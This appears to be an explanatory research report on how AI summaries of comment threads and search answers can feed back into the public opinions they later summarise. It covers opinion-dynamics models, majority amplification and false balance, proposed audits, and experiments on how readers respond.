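# Feedback loops between AI summaries of public opinion and the opinions they later summarize

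## What is the loop, and how can it be modelled?

People increasingly learn what others think from AI systems. A search engine, chatbot or website collects comments, posts or reviews and produces an opinion summary, an AI-written account of what a group thinks. The summary may be prose, a percentage or a single stated position. Some readers then change their minds or post differently, and the next summary draws on those posts, creating a feedback loop between the summaries and the opinions they describe.

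Suppose a local newspaper runs a story on a plan to close the high street to cars, and 100 people comment, 60 in favour and 40 against. The newspaper's software puts a digest at the top of the thread saying that most readers welcome the closure, though some shopkeepers worry about deliveries. Later visitors see the digest before any comment, and many read no further. A few doubters become less sceptical. A few opponents conclude that they are outnumbered and leave without commenting, and one or two write something angrier than they had planned. By evening the thread has 150 comments, 100 of them in favour, and the software writes a new digest. Nobody reading it can tell how much of the rise in support from 60% to 67% was caused by the old one.

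### Four links

The loop has four links: people express opinions, a system samples and summarizes them, readers respond, and the responses enter the next sample. If any link fails, summaries may still influence people, but that influence does not reach later summaries.

*Opinion dynamics*, a review by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), distinguishes private opinions from public ones. People may overstate a view in public, for instance as a bargaining signal, or tone it down under pressure to conform. They may also say nothing when their view is unpopular, which political scientists call a spiral of silence. A digest can therefore change a comment thread by affecting who writes, even if it changes no one's mind.

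Summarizing then compresses whatever people did express. *Response-Aware Coarse-Graining in Summary-Mediated Opinion Dynamics* (Araújo, 2026) treats a summary as a function that takes the spread of opinions in a discussion and returns a simpler one. A summary that states a single position returns one point, a "both sides" paragraph returns two, and a longer digest returns more. A summary can preserve the positions without preserving the share of people who hold each one. The prevalence error is the difference between the share who hold a view and the share the summary implies. If readers of the high-street digest take "most" to mean 80%, the error is 20 percentage points. This is called majority amplification, because the larger side looks larger than it is. If the digest had described readers as evenly split, the error would have been in the opposite direction, towards false balance.

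Starnini and colleagues distinguish three ways readers can respond to a message. Under assimilation, a person moves towards the message's position, and under distancing, they move away from it. Under directional updating, any message in favour makes the person more favourable and any message against makes them more opposed, wherever they started. These responses are hard for an observer to tell apart. If someone strongly against the closure reads a mildly critical digest and becomes more opposed, they might be distancing themselves from its milder position or updating in the direction of its criticism.

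The last link, re-entry, depends on which readers write back, since a reader who changes their mind but doesn't post adds nothing to the thread. The order in which readers respond may also matter, because later readers can rationally copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence (an information cascade).

### Fast and slow routes, and the difference from a newspaper line

Responses get back into summaries by two routes. The faster route is live retrieval, in which a comment digest refreshes or an answer engine (an AI system that writes answers to questions using retrieved pages, training data or both) fetches that morning's posts. Each round takes minutes to days. The slower route is training, which takes months. Developers train a new model on text collected from the web, and the model then describes public opinion partly from what it learned. Training also raises a separate worry about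 model collapse, in which successive generations of models lose variety or accuracy as they learn from earlier models' output.

Editorials and broadcasters have always told audiences what people think, but their line stays fixed when the audience's opinions change, whereas an AI summary changes with those opinions. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) sets out in modern form a 1960s model by Taylor that covers the newspaper case, representing media as sources with constant opinions. If every person hears at least one source, directly or through other people, then everyone's final opinion depends only on what the sources broadcast and how strongly each one influences people, not on anyone's starting opinion. With an AI summary, the starting opinions cannot drop out in this way, because the summary is made from them.

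The slow route is somewhere between the two. The model's stored picture of public opinion stays fixed, like an editorial, until the developers retrain the model, which abruptly changes the picture to a new value.

### How many people see these summaries

Published figures count AI answers of every kind, and nobody seems to count opinion summaries separately. The figures therefore measure the size of the whole channel, not the feedback loop within it.

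AI summaries reach a large audience. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 77% of US adults come across them in search results at least sometimes. The Pew Research Center had put the share at 65% in August 2025. Fewer people read them. In February 2026, 60% said they ever do, according to the Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*, and the share fell with age, from 72% of adults under 30 to 38% of those 65 and over. Worldwide, AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above Google's search results, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to the company's *I/O 2026* (2026). Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, added that AI Mode, Google's conversational search, had passed 1 billion. Platforms are building similar tools into their own pages. In June 2026, more than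 140 million people used Ask YouTube, which answers questions about individual videos and gives quick takeaways from them.

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people across its markets use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Among the youngest group, 17% do. Only 1% of people call chatbots their main source, and 34% of users ask for summaries. Broader measures are higher. In a nine-country survey, 38% had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*), and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI news summary (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*).

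Across 27 markets, the Reuters Institute found that 9% of respondents used chatbots for news but only 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original sources, so fewer than half of users do so regularly. For the rest, the summary may be most of what they see of other people's views on a story. Use is also higher at the political extremes, at 16% of people on the far left and 15% on the far right. If those people also comment more than average, the overlap between people who read the summaries and people who write the comments is larger than the 10% figure suggests.

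### Three models of how opinions move

Mathematical models of opinion represent each person by a number. Let xᵢ(k) be the opinion of person i in round k. Suppose this opinion is an estimate of the percentage by which closing the high street would cut traffic injuries, so that it can be right or wrong.

In the DeGroot model each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they hear, their own included:

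xᵢ(k+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(k)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j, and each person's weights add up to 1. Proskurnikov and Tempo give an example with three people in a row, where the middle person hears both neighbours and the other two hear only the middle person. In each round, everyone takes the plain average of their own opinion and the opinions they hear. If the three start, in order, at 0, 70 and 35, they move to 35, 35 and 52.5 after one round and 35, 40.8 and 43.75 after two, and eventually converge on 40. This is higher than the plain average of the starting opinions, 35, because the final value gives them weights of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. The middle person's opinion gets more weight because two people hear it, while only one hears each of the others.

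This model produces agreement under weak conditions. If everyone gives at least some weight to their own view, opinions always settle, and they settle on a single value whenever at least one person influences everyone else, directly or through a chain. Even strong homophily, the tendency to listen mostly to one's own group, only slows the process as long as some chain connects the groups. This was a problem for early modellers, because real societies go on disagreeing. In the 1960s Robert Abelson asked "what on earth one must assume" to get lasting division from such equations.

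One answer is that people never quite let go of where they began. The Friedkin-Johnsen model is the DeGroot model with a permanent pull on each person back to their original opinion:

xᵢ(k+1) = (1 − gᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(k) + gᵢ xᵢ(0)

The number gᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the pull. If two people start at 20 and 60, and each gives half their weight to the pair's current average and half to their original view, they move to 30 and 50. The average is still 40 in the next round, so they stay there, with half their original disagreement remaining permanently. Proskurnikov and Tempo give a four-person example, with opinions on a scale from −1 to 1, in which one person always stays at 0.6 and the others start at −1, −0.2 and 1. Under DeGroot, the other three all end up at 0.6. If each person's pull back to their starting point equals the weight they give their own opinion, solving the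 equations puts those three at about 0.17, 0.35 and 0.67. This model has the best empirical support of the three discussed here, since experimenters have validated it on small and medium-sized groups.

The other answer is that people ignore views too far from their own. Bounded confidence is the assumption that people are influenced only by opinions close enough to their own. In one common form:

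xᵢ(k+1) = the average of xⱼ(k) over everyone j, including i, with |xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k)| ≤ ε

The threshold ε is the greatest distance at which a person still takes another opinion into account. With ε = 20 and three people at 20, 35 and 80, the first two meet at 27.5 and the third stays at 80. If all three see an accurate digest giving the average as 45 before their opinions move, only the person at 35 is close enough to take it into account.

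A summary enters any of these models as one more voice. If pᵢ(k) is the average of the people whom person i hears, and s(k) is the position in the summary, then a simple update is:

xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) + h[(1 − λ)(pᵢ(k) − xᵢ(k)) + λ(s(k) − xᵢ(k))]

The step size h sets how far people's opinions move in one round. The summary weight λ is the share of a person's opinion update that comes from the AI summary rather than from other people. Araújo uses a continuous-time version with the same split, so more attention to the summary means less attention to other people. The model is a loop because the system computes the summary s(k) from the opinions in round k, then computes it again after people react. Araújo did not fit the model to human data or to any deployed system, so it is useful for showing what its assumptions imply.

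### Agreement, movement and accuracy

Consensus is a state in which everyone's opinion has converged to the same value, whether or not that value is correct. Real groups only approximate it, and measuring how closely is not simple. Starnini and colleagues compare a population with 85% against, nobody neutral and 15% in favour with one that has 10% against, 80% neutral and 10% in favour. The first has the bigger majority, but opinions in the second are closer together, and there is no impartial way to decide which population agrees more. The usual measure for numerical opinions is their variance or its square root, the standard deviation, both of which fall to zero at consensus.

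Fragmentation means that people separate into several groups, with similar opinions inside each group and different ones between groups. Polarization means either that opinions are gathered in two opposed groups or that such groups are moving apart. Scholars agree that the extreme case is two equal camps at opposite ends of the scale, but they have no standard way to rank the cases in between. If the standard deviation is rescaled so that this extreme scores 1, opinions spread evenly across the whole scale score about 0.58. Psychologists use "group polarization" differently, for a group that moves together towards an extreme. This report calls that a movement of the average, and the group may well agree more afterwards than before.

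Shrinking variance, movement of the average and accuracy are separate outcomes, so a digest can bring people together without informing them. An example with two people shows this. They start at 20 and 60, and each moves halfway towards a signal every round while listening to nobody else (so h = ½ and λ = 1). The first signal is an accurate digest of their average. The second is a digest with a constant prevalence error of 10 points, which implies that 60% of people hold the higher estimate when only half do, so readers take the average to be 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44 instead of 40. The third is a newspaper that prints 80 every day.

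| Signal | Gap between the two people at the start and after rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Where both end up | Final error if the true value is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate digest | 40, 20, 10, 5 | 40 | 10 |
| Digest with a 10-point prevalence error | 40, 20, 10, 5 | 44 | 6 |
| Fixed newspaper line | 40, 20, 10, 5 | 80 | 30 |

Disagreement shrinks at exactly the same pace in all three cases, so an observer who tracked only disagreement could not tell an honest digest from a skewed one, or either from propaganda. Araújo proves a general version of this. As long as every position in the summary is close enough to attract every reader, the average opinion moves at λ times the difference between the average implied by the summary and the real one, while disagreement evolves as if the summary contained no error.

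The other two columns don't determine accuracy either. In the table, the skewed digest leaves people nearer the truth than the accurate one, but only by luck. If the true value were 35, the accurate digest would leave an error of 5 and the skewed one an error of 9. Whether talking made the three people in a row more accurate depends on whether we measure the error of the group's average or the errors of its members. If the true value is 35, their average started exactly right and ended 5 too high, but the mean individual error fell from about 23 to 5.

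Accuracy can also mean whether people are right about each other's opinions. People can be wrong about how many of their neighbours like a car-free street, even though liking it can't be wrong in the way a belief about injuries can. For matters of taste, this is the only kind of accuracy, and the prevalence error measures the summary's contribution to it.

A fixed source, such as a newspaper, determines the average opinion by itself, and only the newspaper's owner can change it. With a digest, everyone who comments influences the signal, including people who are repeating what an earlier digest led them to believe. The remaining question is which of these outcomes follows when people see a summary of their own opinions.

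## Do AI summaries report the real spread of opinion?

Araújo treats the summarizer as a function that takes in opinions and outputs the positions a reader perceives in the summary. Two summaries with different wording therefore count as the same output if readers perceive the same positions in both.

Most of the tests below found that AI summaries underrepresent minority or unusual views. Few of them measured what share of people a reader would place on each side, though that estimate matters most for the feedback loop.

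### Where the errors come from

Sampling error arises before the software summarizes anything, because people who post differ from people who don't, and because a retrieval system may fetch only some of the posts. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined government consultations on AI in three countries. In Australia, individuals sent 36% of the submissions, firms 24%, and universities and think tanks 15%, so even a perfect summary of them would be a poor guide to what Australians think.

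Prevalence error changes the shares. Take 100 comments on the high-street closure, 55 in favour and 45 against, and imagine a graph with the real share in favour along the bottom and the share a reader would infer up the side. An accurate summarizer gives a straight diagonal line, so 55% comes out as 55%. False balance gives a flatter line that crosses the diagonal at 50%. Majority amplification gives an S-shaped curve that also crosses at 50% but is steeper there, so it runs below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right. Araújo writes the two distortions as follows, with q for the real share and q̂ for the inferred one:

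False balance: q̂ = ½ + c(q − ½), with c at least 0 and less than 1

Majority amplification: q̂/(1 − q̂) = [q/(1 − q)]ᵃ, with a greater than 1

The second formula raises the odds to the power a. When a = 2, odds of 55 to 45 (1.22) become 1.49, so a share of 55% becomes 60%.

| Real share in favour | Accurate summary | Majority amplification (a = 2) | False balance (c = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
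| 55% | 55% | 60% | 52.5% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | 62.5% |
| 95% | 95% | 99.7% | 72.5% |

At 55/45 both errors are small. With a = 2, the amplification error peaks at about 15 points when the real split is near 74/26, then shrinks because the minority is already small. A digest that gives only one position ("readers support the closure") is the extreme case. Its curve is a step, so if six of the 55 supporters changed sides, the implied support would fall from 100% to zero.

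A summary can also report the share of people in each camp correctly but understate how far apart the camps are. Suppose 55 people think the closure would cut injuries by 60% and 45 think it would cut them by 20%, so the average is 42%. A digest that describes the camps as expecting "about 50%" and "about 30%" keeps almost the same average but halves the distance between them, so a reader perceives about a quarter of the real variance.

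Omission is the loss of a whole position. If three of the 55 supporters want the closure only at weekends, a digest can report the 55/45 split correctly and still leave out their proposal. In a model where people move towards nearby opinions, ignore more distant ones and move away from the most distant, Araújo proves that a summary with fewer positions than the discussion changes the pressure on at least one person, except in special arrangements of opinions. The minimum change is proportional to the share of the smallest group.

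### Early tests, and two meanings of fair

Lei, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization*, measured whether summaries were more one-sided than their sources. They trained a classifier to score how positive each sentence is, from 0 to 1. For each of 200 Amazon products, they then compared the average score of the reviews with that of their summary. The mean gap was 0.29 for CopyCat, a system from 2020, 0.19 for GPT-3.5, 0.17 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for human professionals. On political news, where the score ran from liberal to conservative, GPT-4's gap was 0.21, compared with 0.18 for LexRank, a much older program that copies out the most central sentences.

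These averages have no sign, so they don't show which side the summaries favored. The evidence for amplification comes from plots for CopyCat and some other systems, whose summaries of mostly positive reviews were more positive than the reviews. The human benchmark is also imprecise, because its summaries came from professional review sites, whose writers may never have read the customers' reviews.

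Huang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Bias in Opinion Summarisation Through the Perspective of Opinion Diversity*, tested whether summaries leave out opinions. They gave eight summarizers 178 clusters of about 20 tweets each on Covid topics. A classifier labelled every tweet and every summary sentence as for, against or neutral, and the researchers scored how well the two sets of labels matched, with 1 as a perfect match. On face masks, BART, a summarization model from 2020, scored 0.81, ChatGPT 0.60 and a sentence-copying program called TextRank 0.26. Another sentence-copying program, Hybrid-TFIDF, produced the summaries most similar to the tweets overall but scored only 0.37 for covering the range of stances, so similarity to the tweets did not guarantee that a summary included dissenting views.

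The two teams defined a fair summary differently. Lei and colleagues wanted each side to get space in proportion to its size. Huang and colleagues wanted every stance to appear, however few people held it, so a summary that described a thread with a 95/5 split only as "opinions differ" would score well on their measure. A developer who optimizes for coverage alone could therefore fix omissions in a way that creates false balance.

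### Tests of newer models

Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, came closer to plotting the curve because they built the inputs themselves. They assembled 900 sets of 30 political tweets and 900 sets of eight product reviews, with a third of the sets evenly split and the rest 75/25 in one direction or the other. Five models, the strongest of them GPT-4o, summarized the sets. When the prompt simply asked for a summary, 55% to 58% of the summaries in one of the two tasks failed a yes-or-no test of fair representation.

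Asking a model to count the sides before writing did little to reduce failures. On its own, the instruction raised the failure rate for four of the five models. It did better when combined with step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 55% to 51%. The test flags a shortfall for either side, so a failure could mean majority amplification or false balance.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) is the largest test of AI summaries on public questions. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten topics and had 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarize them. Other participants rated summaries against their own opinions, and the researchers used those ratings to train a small model to score, from 0 to 1, how well a summary captured each person's opinion.

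To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They asked each person whether their view differed from that of most Americans. People who said yes got lower scores from every model, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. A second method used software to find opinions with unusual content, regardless of how people saw their own position. These opinions also got lower scores from most models, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Random groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the gaps.

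The gaps look small, but the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07 in overall score. It is less clear what the summaries left out, because the two methods picked out largely different people, with an overlap below 10%. Many of those who felt outnumbered had written hesitant answers that resembled everyone else's. On the tariff question, the software searched for outliers within each side, so it found people with rare reasons, such as one who thought tariffs would restart conversations about race. A summary could omit that argument and still report the split over tariffs accurately. The judge is also imperfect. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model.

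Scores rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. Neither this benchmark nor *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), a test on news articles, found that an opinion's position in the input made a meaningful difference. These tests therefore give little support to the worry that a summary simply repeats whoever commented first, provided the system reads the whole thread.

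Models capture less of the variety in public opinion when they have no comments to read and must generate the public's views themselves. *DOCKET* (2026) compared model-written feedback on proposed US regulations with comments that people and organisations had submitted. Procedural points made up 60% of the models' claims and 16% of the human ones. Claims from personal experience almost disappeared in the model-written feedback, making up 0.8% of the total. In the real comments, industry wrote mostly about cost, unions about safety and law firms about legal authority, and no single group raised every concern.

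### Less varied than a search, more varied than before

*DOCKET* covers only one kind of document. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Copenhagen, measured variety in AI answers on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. The researchers put 200 differently worded requests about each topic to 27 AI systems released between late 2022 and 2025, and got 1.7 million answers.

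To count distinct claims, they first had a language model break each answer into single statements, 70 million in all. Another program then grouped statements with the same meaning, treating two statements as equivalent if each implied the other (mutual entailment). For example, "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was the year the Berlin Wall came down" would count as one claim.

Simply counting the groups would give a claim that appears once the same importance as one that appears in every answer. The researchers used a measure from ecology called Hill-Shannon diversity:

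D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all statements that fall in group i. If four claims are equally common, D is 4. If one makes up 70% of the statements and the other three 10% each, D is about 2.6, meaning the answers are about as varied as a set of 2.6 equally common claims. Because a more varied source takes longer to exhaust, the researchers also trimmed the samples so that each covered a similar fraction of what its system would eventually produce.

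The top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110 for variety on average, 18.7% more than the most varied AI system, GPT-5, which scored 2,621. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) misreports this as GPT-5 being 18.7% less varied than search, when the correct figure is 15.7%. The true gap is larger because the researchers could not fully adjust the search sample.

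That gap is for the best system. The study's regression estimates put a typical model at about 940 when answering from memory and about 1,600 with retrieved web pages, and even the higher figure is roughly half the score for search. Large models gave less varied answers than small ones from the same families, perhaps because they memorize more. But variety rose over the three years in every family except Qwen, with the biggest jumps in GPT-5 and Gemma 3. That rise counts against the idea that answers narrow steadily as models improve.

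The variety of claims only partly reflects the spread of opinion. A false claim adds as much to the score as a true one, and a system could list every argument about nuclear weapons while giving badly wrong estimates of how many people accept each. The comparison also favours search, since few people read 40 pages. But few people ask a chatbot the same question 200 ways either, so a single answer is probably much narrower than these scores suggest.

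### Systems built to keep the minority in

Developers can design AI systems to avoid amplifying the majority view. The best-tested example is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements a divided group can accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tried it on 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of about five.

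Each group member privately writes an opinion. One model drafts many candidate statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system then holds a simulated election in which every member's predicted ranking counts equally. Members rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system revises the statement, and members vote again.

To measure the minority's influence, the researchers converted every opinion and statement into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and placed each on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then found the mixture of the majority's and minority's positions that best reproduced the statement's position. Minorities averaged 29% of a group, and their weight in this mixture was 0.29 for the first statements, equal to their share. After the criticisms, it rose to 0.36. A 71/29 group was therefore represented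 as 64/36, which in the terms used above is a mild false balance, with c at about two thirds.

This is the best evidence that a summarizer need not amplify the majority. But the result is an average across groups, and *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that the method doesn't guarantee a minority any influence in a particular group. The line used to measure opinions is also approximate, since an opinion's position on it had a correlation of 0.64 with the writer's own rating of the issue. And a minority in a group of five is one or two people who can each object to the draft, while the 45 opponents in a comment thread cannot.

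Giving the minority extra weight in the statement did not stop the majority from gaining. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. The gap between the share agreeing and the share disagreeing widened by about eight points on average, which is equivalent to four people in 100 switching sides. The gap did not change in groups whose members read each other's opinions without a mediator. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements were no more likely to move towards the majority, so biased statements do not seem to explain the shift.

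Other tools present several positions instead of a single statement, and *Habermolt* (2026) describes two approaches. Pol.is, a consultation platform older than the Habermas Machine, has participants vote on one another's comments and maps the clusters of people who vote alike. More recently, researchers have designed methods for choosing a slate of statements that guarantee proportional representation, so if a fifth of the participants share a view, roughly one statement in five should reflect it. Both approaches give longer answers than most people want from a search box.

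### Do answer engines follow the majority at all?

All of this assumes that the output depends on what people think. That is a safe assumption for a digest generated from people's comments, but it may not hold for an answer engine that relies on its training.

Some evidence suggests that training alone captures public opinion. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* cites a growing number of studies in which answers sampled from models come surprisingly close to real surveys on politics, voting and moral questions. One explanation is that a model acts as a distilled crowd because so many people contributed to its training text. *Implicit bias in digital health* adds the hypothesis that the match is best where people agree, and that on divided questions a model may show majority amplification, inflating a view that is only slightly more common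 in its training data.

But the survey comparisons use many answers from each model, whereas a person asking a question sees only one. If a model favours the closure in 55% of its answers, those answers together match the split in the thread, but a reader who gets a single stated position sees no disagreement.

Other evidence suggests that models favour existing policies. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports an experiment by Seth Wynes and colleagues at the University of Waterloo, who gave six chatbots policy dilemmas in two versions. In one, a political staffer is considering a new rule that would stop wind turbines while birds migrate, giving up 1% of the emissions the turbines save. In the other, the rule is already in force and the staffer is considering repeal. Across 28,800 responses, the chatbots backed the policy about 70% of the time when it already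 existed and 34% when it was new. Differences between chatbots explained only 6.2% of the variation.

People also favour the status quo, so a model that copied public opinion perfectly would show some of this gap. It probably wouldn't show all of it, because in tests described in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, models preferred inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than humans did. Both experiments asked for advice, though, and a chatbot might advise against a policy while correctly reporting that most people want it. Training choices also affect factual answers. Wright and colleagues found that for five of eight countries, answers in English about local topics matched English Wikipedia more closely than Wikipedia in the local language.

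A simple formula covers the cases in between. Let p be the support implied by the model's training and w the weight the model gives it:

q̂ = (1 − w)q + wp

If training implies 30% support for car-free streets and w is ½, a summary of a thread with 55% in favour reports 42.5%, so the majority looks like a minority. False balance cannot do this, because it pulls every split towards 50% without crossing it. At w = 1 the line on the graph is flat, and the answer engine behaves like the newspaper in the previous section. This breaks the fast route of the loop, however many people read the answers.

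### An audit with known inputs

Araújo says researchers should estimate the distortion formulas from controlled inputs and outputs. The *REFER* experiment by Huang and colleagues supplies half of the design, but it used only three splits. None was close to 55/45, where a small error can change which side seems comfortably ahead.

A fuller audit would start with real comments that people have labelled as for or against, matched for length and tone. The auditors would assemble threads of 100 comments at splits from 5/95 to 95/5, with extra threads near 50/50, on perhaps 20 topics. Each system would summarize every thread several times. Readers who had not seen the comments would then estimate how many of the 100 were in favour. The audit needs human readers because a classifier that scores sentences can't show whether people take "most" to mean 55% or 80%. A comparison group would read the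 exact count before making the same kind of estimate, which would show how much of the error comes from the readers themselves.

Plotting the average estimate at each split gives the curve. A slope above 1 at the middle indicates amplification, and a slope below 1 indicates false balance or a pull from training. To tell these two apart, the auditors would swap the sides, turning a thread with 55 in favour into one with 55 against. Both of Araújo's formulas treat the sides alike, so the inferred majority should be the same size after the swap. If it isn't, the system favours one side.

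Checking summaries of closely split opinion takes the most readers, because small errors are harder to detect. If estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points, it takes about 70 independent summary-reader pairs to detect a five-point error 80% of the time, and about eight to detect a 15-point error.

The other errors need separate tests. For omission, auditors can plant a distinctive third view in one, two, five or ten of the 100 comments and record how often it appears in the summary. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) used a suitable check, in which human raters list each distinct opinion in the sources and look for it in the summary. For variety, readers of the summary can place the two camps on a scale, and auditors can compare the distance between them with the real distance. For sampling, auditors can publish the thread on a test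 website, let the answer engine fetch it, and compare the engine's summary with one the same model writes from all 100 comments. Any difference beyond the normal variation between runs comes from what the engine failed to retrieve.

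## Do people change their views after reading an AI summary?

A misleading summary can distort the next one only if readers respond to it. They might change their opinion, keep it but write about something the summary mentioned, or post nothing.

Readers who change their minds, change what they write or stay silent affect the next digest differently. Suppose the thread stands at 60 to 40 and 50 more people are about to comment, 30 in favour and 20 against. If the digest persuades five of the opponents, the thread ends up 63% in favour. If those five keep their opinion but don't post, it ends up 62% in favour. Silence therefore shifts the split more than half as much as persuasion does, and the software can't distinguish the two. If the five only change what they write about, the split stays at 60%, but deliveries probably take up more of the next digest.

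### Percentages and narratives

In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to this example. Their 144 participants read simulated discussion threads on political topics, with or without an AI summary. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote the six threads, some civil and some toxic, in which commenters held strong opinions for or against the topic. One kind of summary gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed, and the other described the main narratives in prose. The participants were all in the US and saw the summaries before the comments, according to CHI 2026 map, a website that reviews papers from the conference where the team presented the work.

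Seeing the percentages moved participants further towards the majority view than reading the comments alone did. The prose summaries made polarised threads look more balanced than they were, and participants changed their opinions less. False balance may therefore slow the feedback loop, since people who don't notice a majority have no reason to follow it.

Araújo based his formulas for false balance and majority amplification on these two formats. The match is good for prose but weaker for percentages. A percentage display can be accurate and still move people towards the majority, in which case the amplification comes from readers' response rather than from a prevalence error. The audit described in the previous section would miss this, because readers would correctly estimate that 70 of 100 commenters were in favour, even though some would then change sides.

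A summary can also change what people believe about the commenters without changing their own opinions. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) surveyed 72 people before and after they used VoicesView, an AI tool that presents public comments from council meetings. The share who agreed that commenters speak up for issues they themselves care about rose from 49% to 62%. The average rating rose only from 3.40 to 3.58, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.057). People may answer differently the second time they take a survey, whatever they have read in between. But the share who believed that commenters can influence the council barely changed, from 49% to 51%, so people weren't simply agreeing more with everything.

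### Summaries that take a side

Most AI search summaries describe an issue rather than what a group of people think about it, so experiments on them are less direct evidence about opinion summaries. But these experiments are much larger, and they measure how much readers' views change.

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Of the 12 results on each page, four emphasised benefits, four emphasised harms and four were neutral. About a fifth of the participants saw only these results. The rest also saw a 100-word summary, at the top or in the middle of the page, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to emphasise either the benefits or the harms.

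Participants then rated their attitude to the product or practice, their intention to use it and their support for a related policy, all on six-point scales. The table gives the average movement towards the summary's stance, compared with people who saw no summary.

| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 points | 0.40 points |
| Intention | 0.15 points (not significant) | 0.35 points |
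| Policy support | 0.06 points (not significant) | 0.34 points |

An effect of 0.38 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen person who had read a benefit summary would have a more favourable attitude than a randomly chosen person who had seen no summary about 57% of the time. Harm summaries appear to have influenced intentions and policy more than benefit summaries did, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

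The GPT-4o summaries contained only information already in the 12 results, and participants spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one. The change in views therefore came from what the summaries selected and emphasized. Benefit summaries had more effect on people who knew little about the issue and on people who trusted AI. But the researchers asked participants how familiar they were with the issue only after showing them the page, so the summary could have affected their answers.

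In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI text can change opinions even when nobody asks for it to be one-sided. Their 1,912 US participants read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's account, while others read a factually accurate GPT-4o summary with a default, liberal or conservative framing. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to act as a historian and teacher.

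Participants then answered questions about current issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia, 3.57 after the default summary, 3.67 after the liberal one and 3.36 after the conservative one. The three summary averages differed from the Wikipedia average by 0.14, 0.28 and 0.13 standard deviations, respectively.

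The result for the default summaries is the most relevant to everyday use but also the weakest. The effect appears in the full sample but not within the liberal, moderate or conservative groups, and a further analysis moderately favoured no effect in each group. A real effect would have to exist in at least one group, but it may be too small to detect in a third of the sample. The evidence for the liberal framing is much stronger, because it moved all three groups by 0.18 to 0.21 points.

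The researchers chose events that few people know about. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell says that summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably have had no effect, because people already have firm attitudes about them. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026) cites earlier studies of search engines with similar findings. Slanted search results and featured snippets (the boxed extracts that search engines displayed before AI summaries) shifted attitudes on debated topics, but people with strong opinions rarely changed them. A digest about a new street closure may therefore influence readers more than one about abortion, because most readers made up their minds about abortion long ago.

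### What people write, and whether they write at all

Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026), in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, studied what people posted in two preregistered experiments, using simulated social media environments where participants could interact. When an AI summary was present, participants' comments were closer to it in meaning. The comments were also of higher quality, with no systematic increase in toxicity or negative emotion, but people engaged less with the threads.

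Similar wording does not imply similar opinions. After reading a digest that mentions deliveries, a supporter might write that vans can come before 9 a.m., and an opponent might write that they can't. Their comments are more alike, but they disagree as much as before. The next digest would still include both sides but cover fewer topics, so a change in wording mainly adds to the problem of omission. A researcher who measured agreement by the similarity of comments would see a consensus that doesn't exist.

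Quality may have risen because the summaries helped people write better comments, or because they put off people who would have written poor ones. Random assignment doesn't separate these explanations, because people decide whether to comment after seeing the summary. Such dropout could also explain the similarity result, if the people who chose not to comment were those with something different to say.

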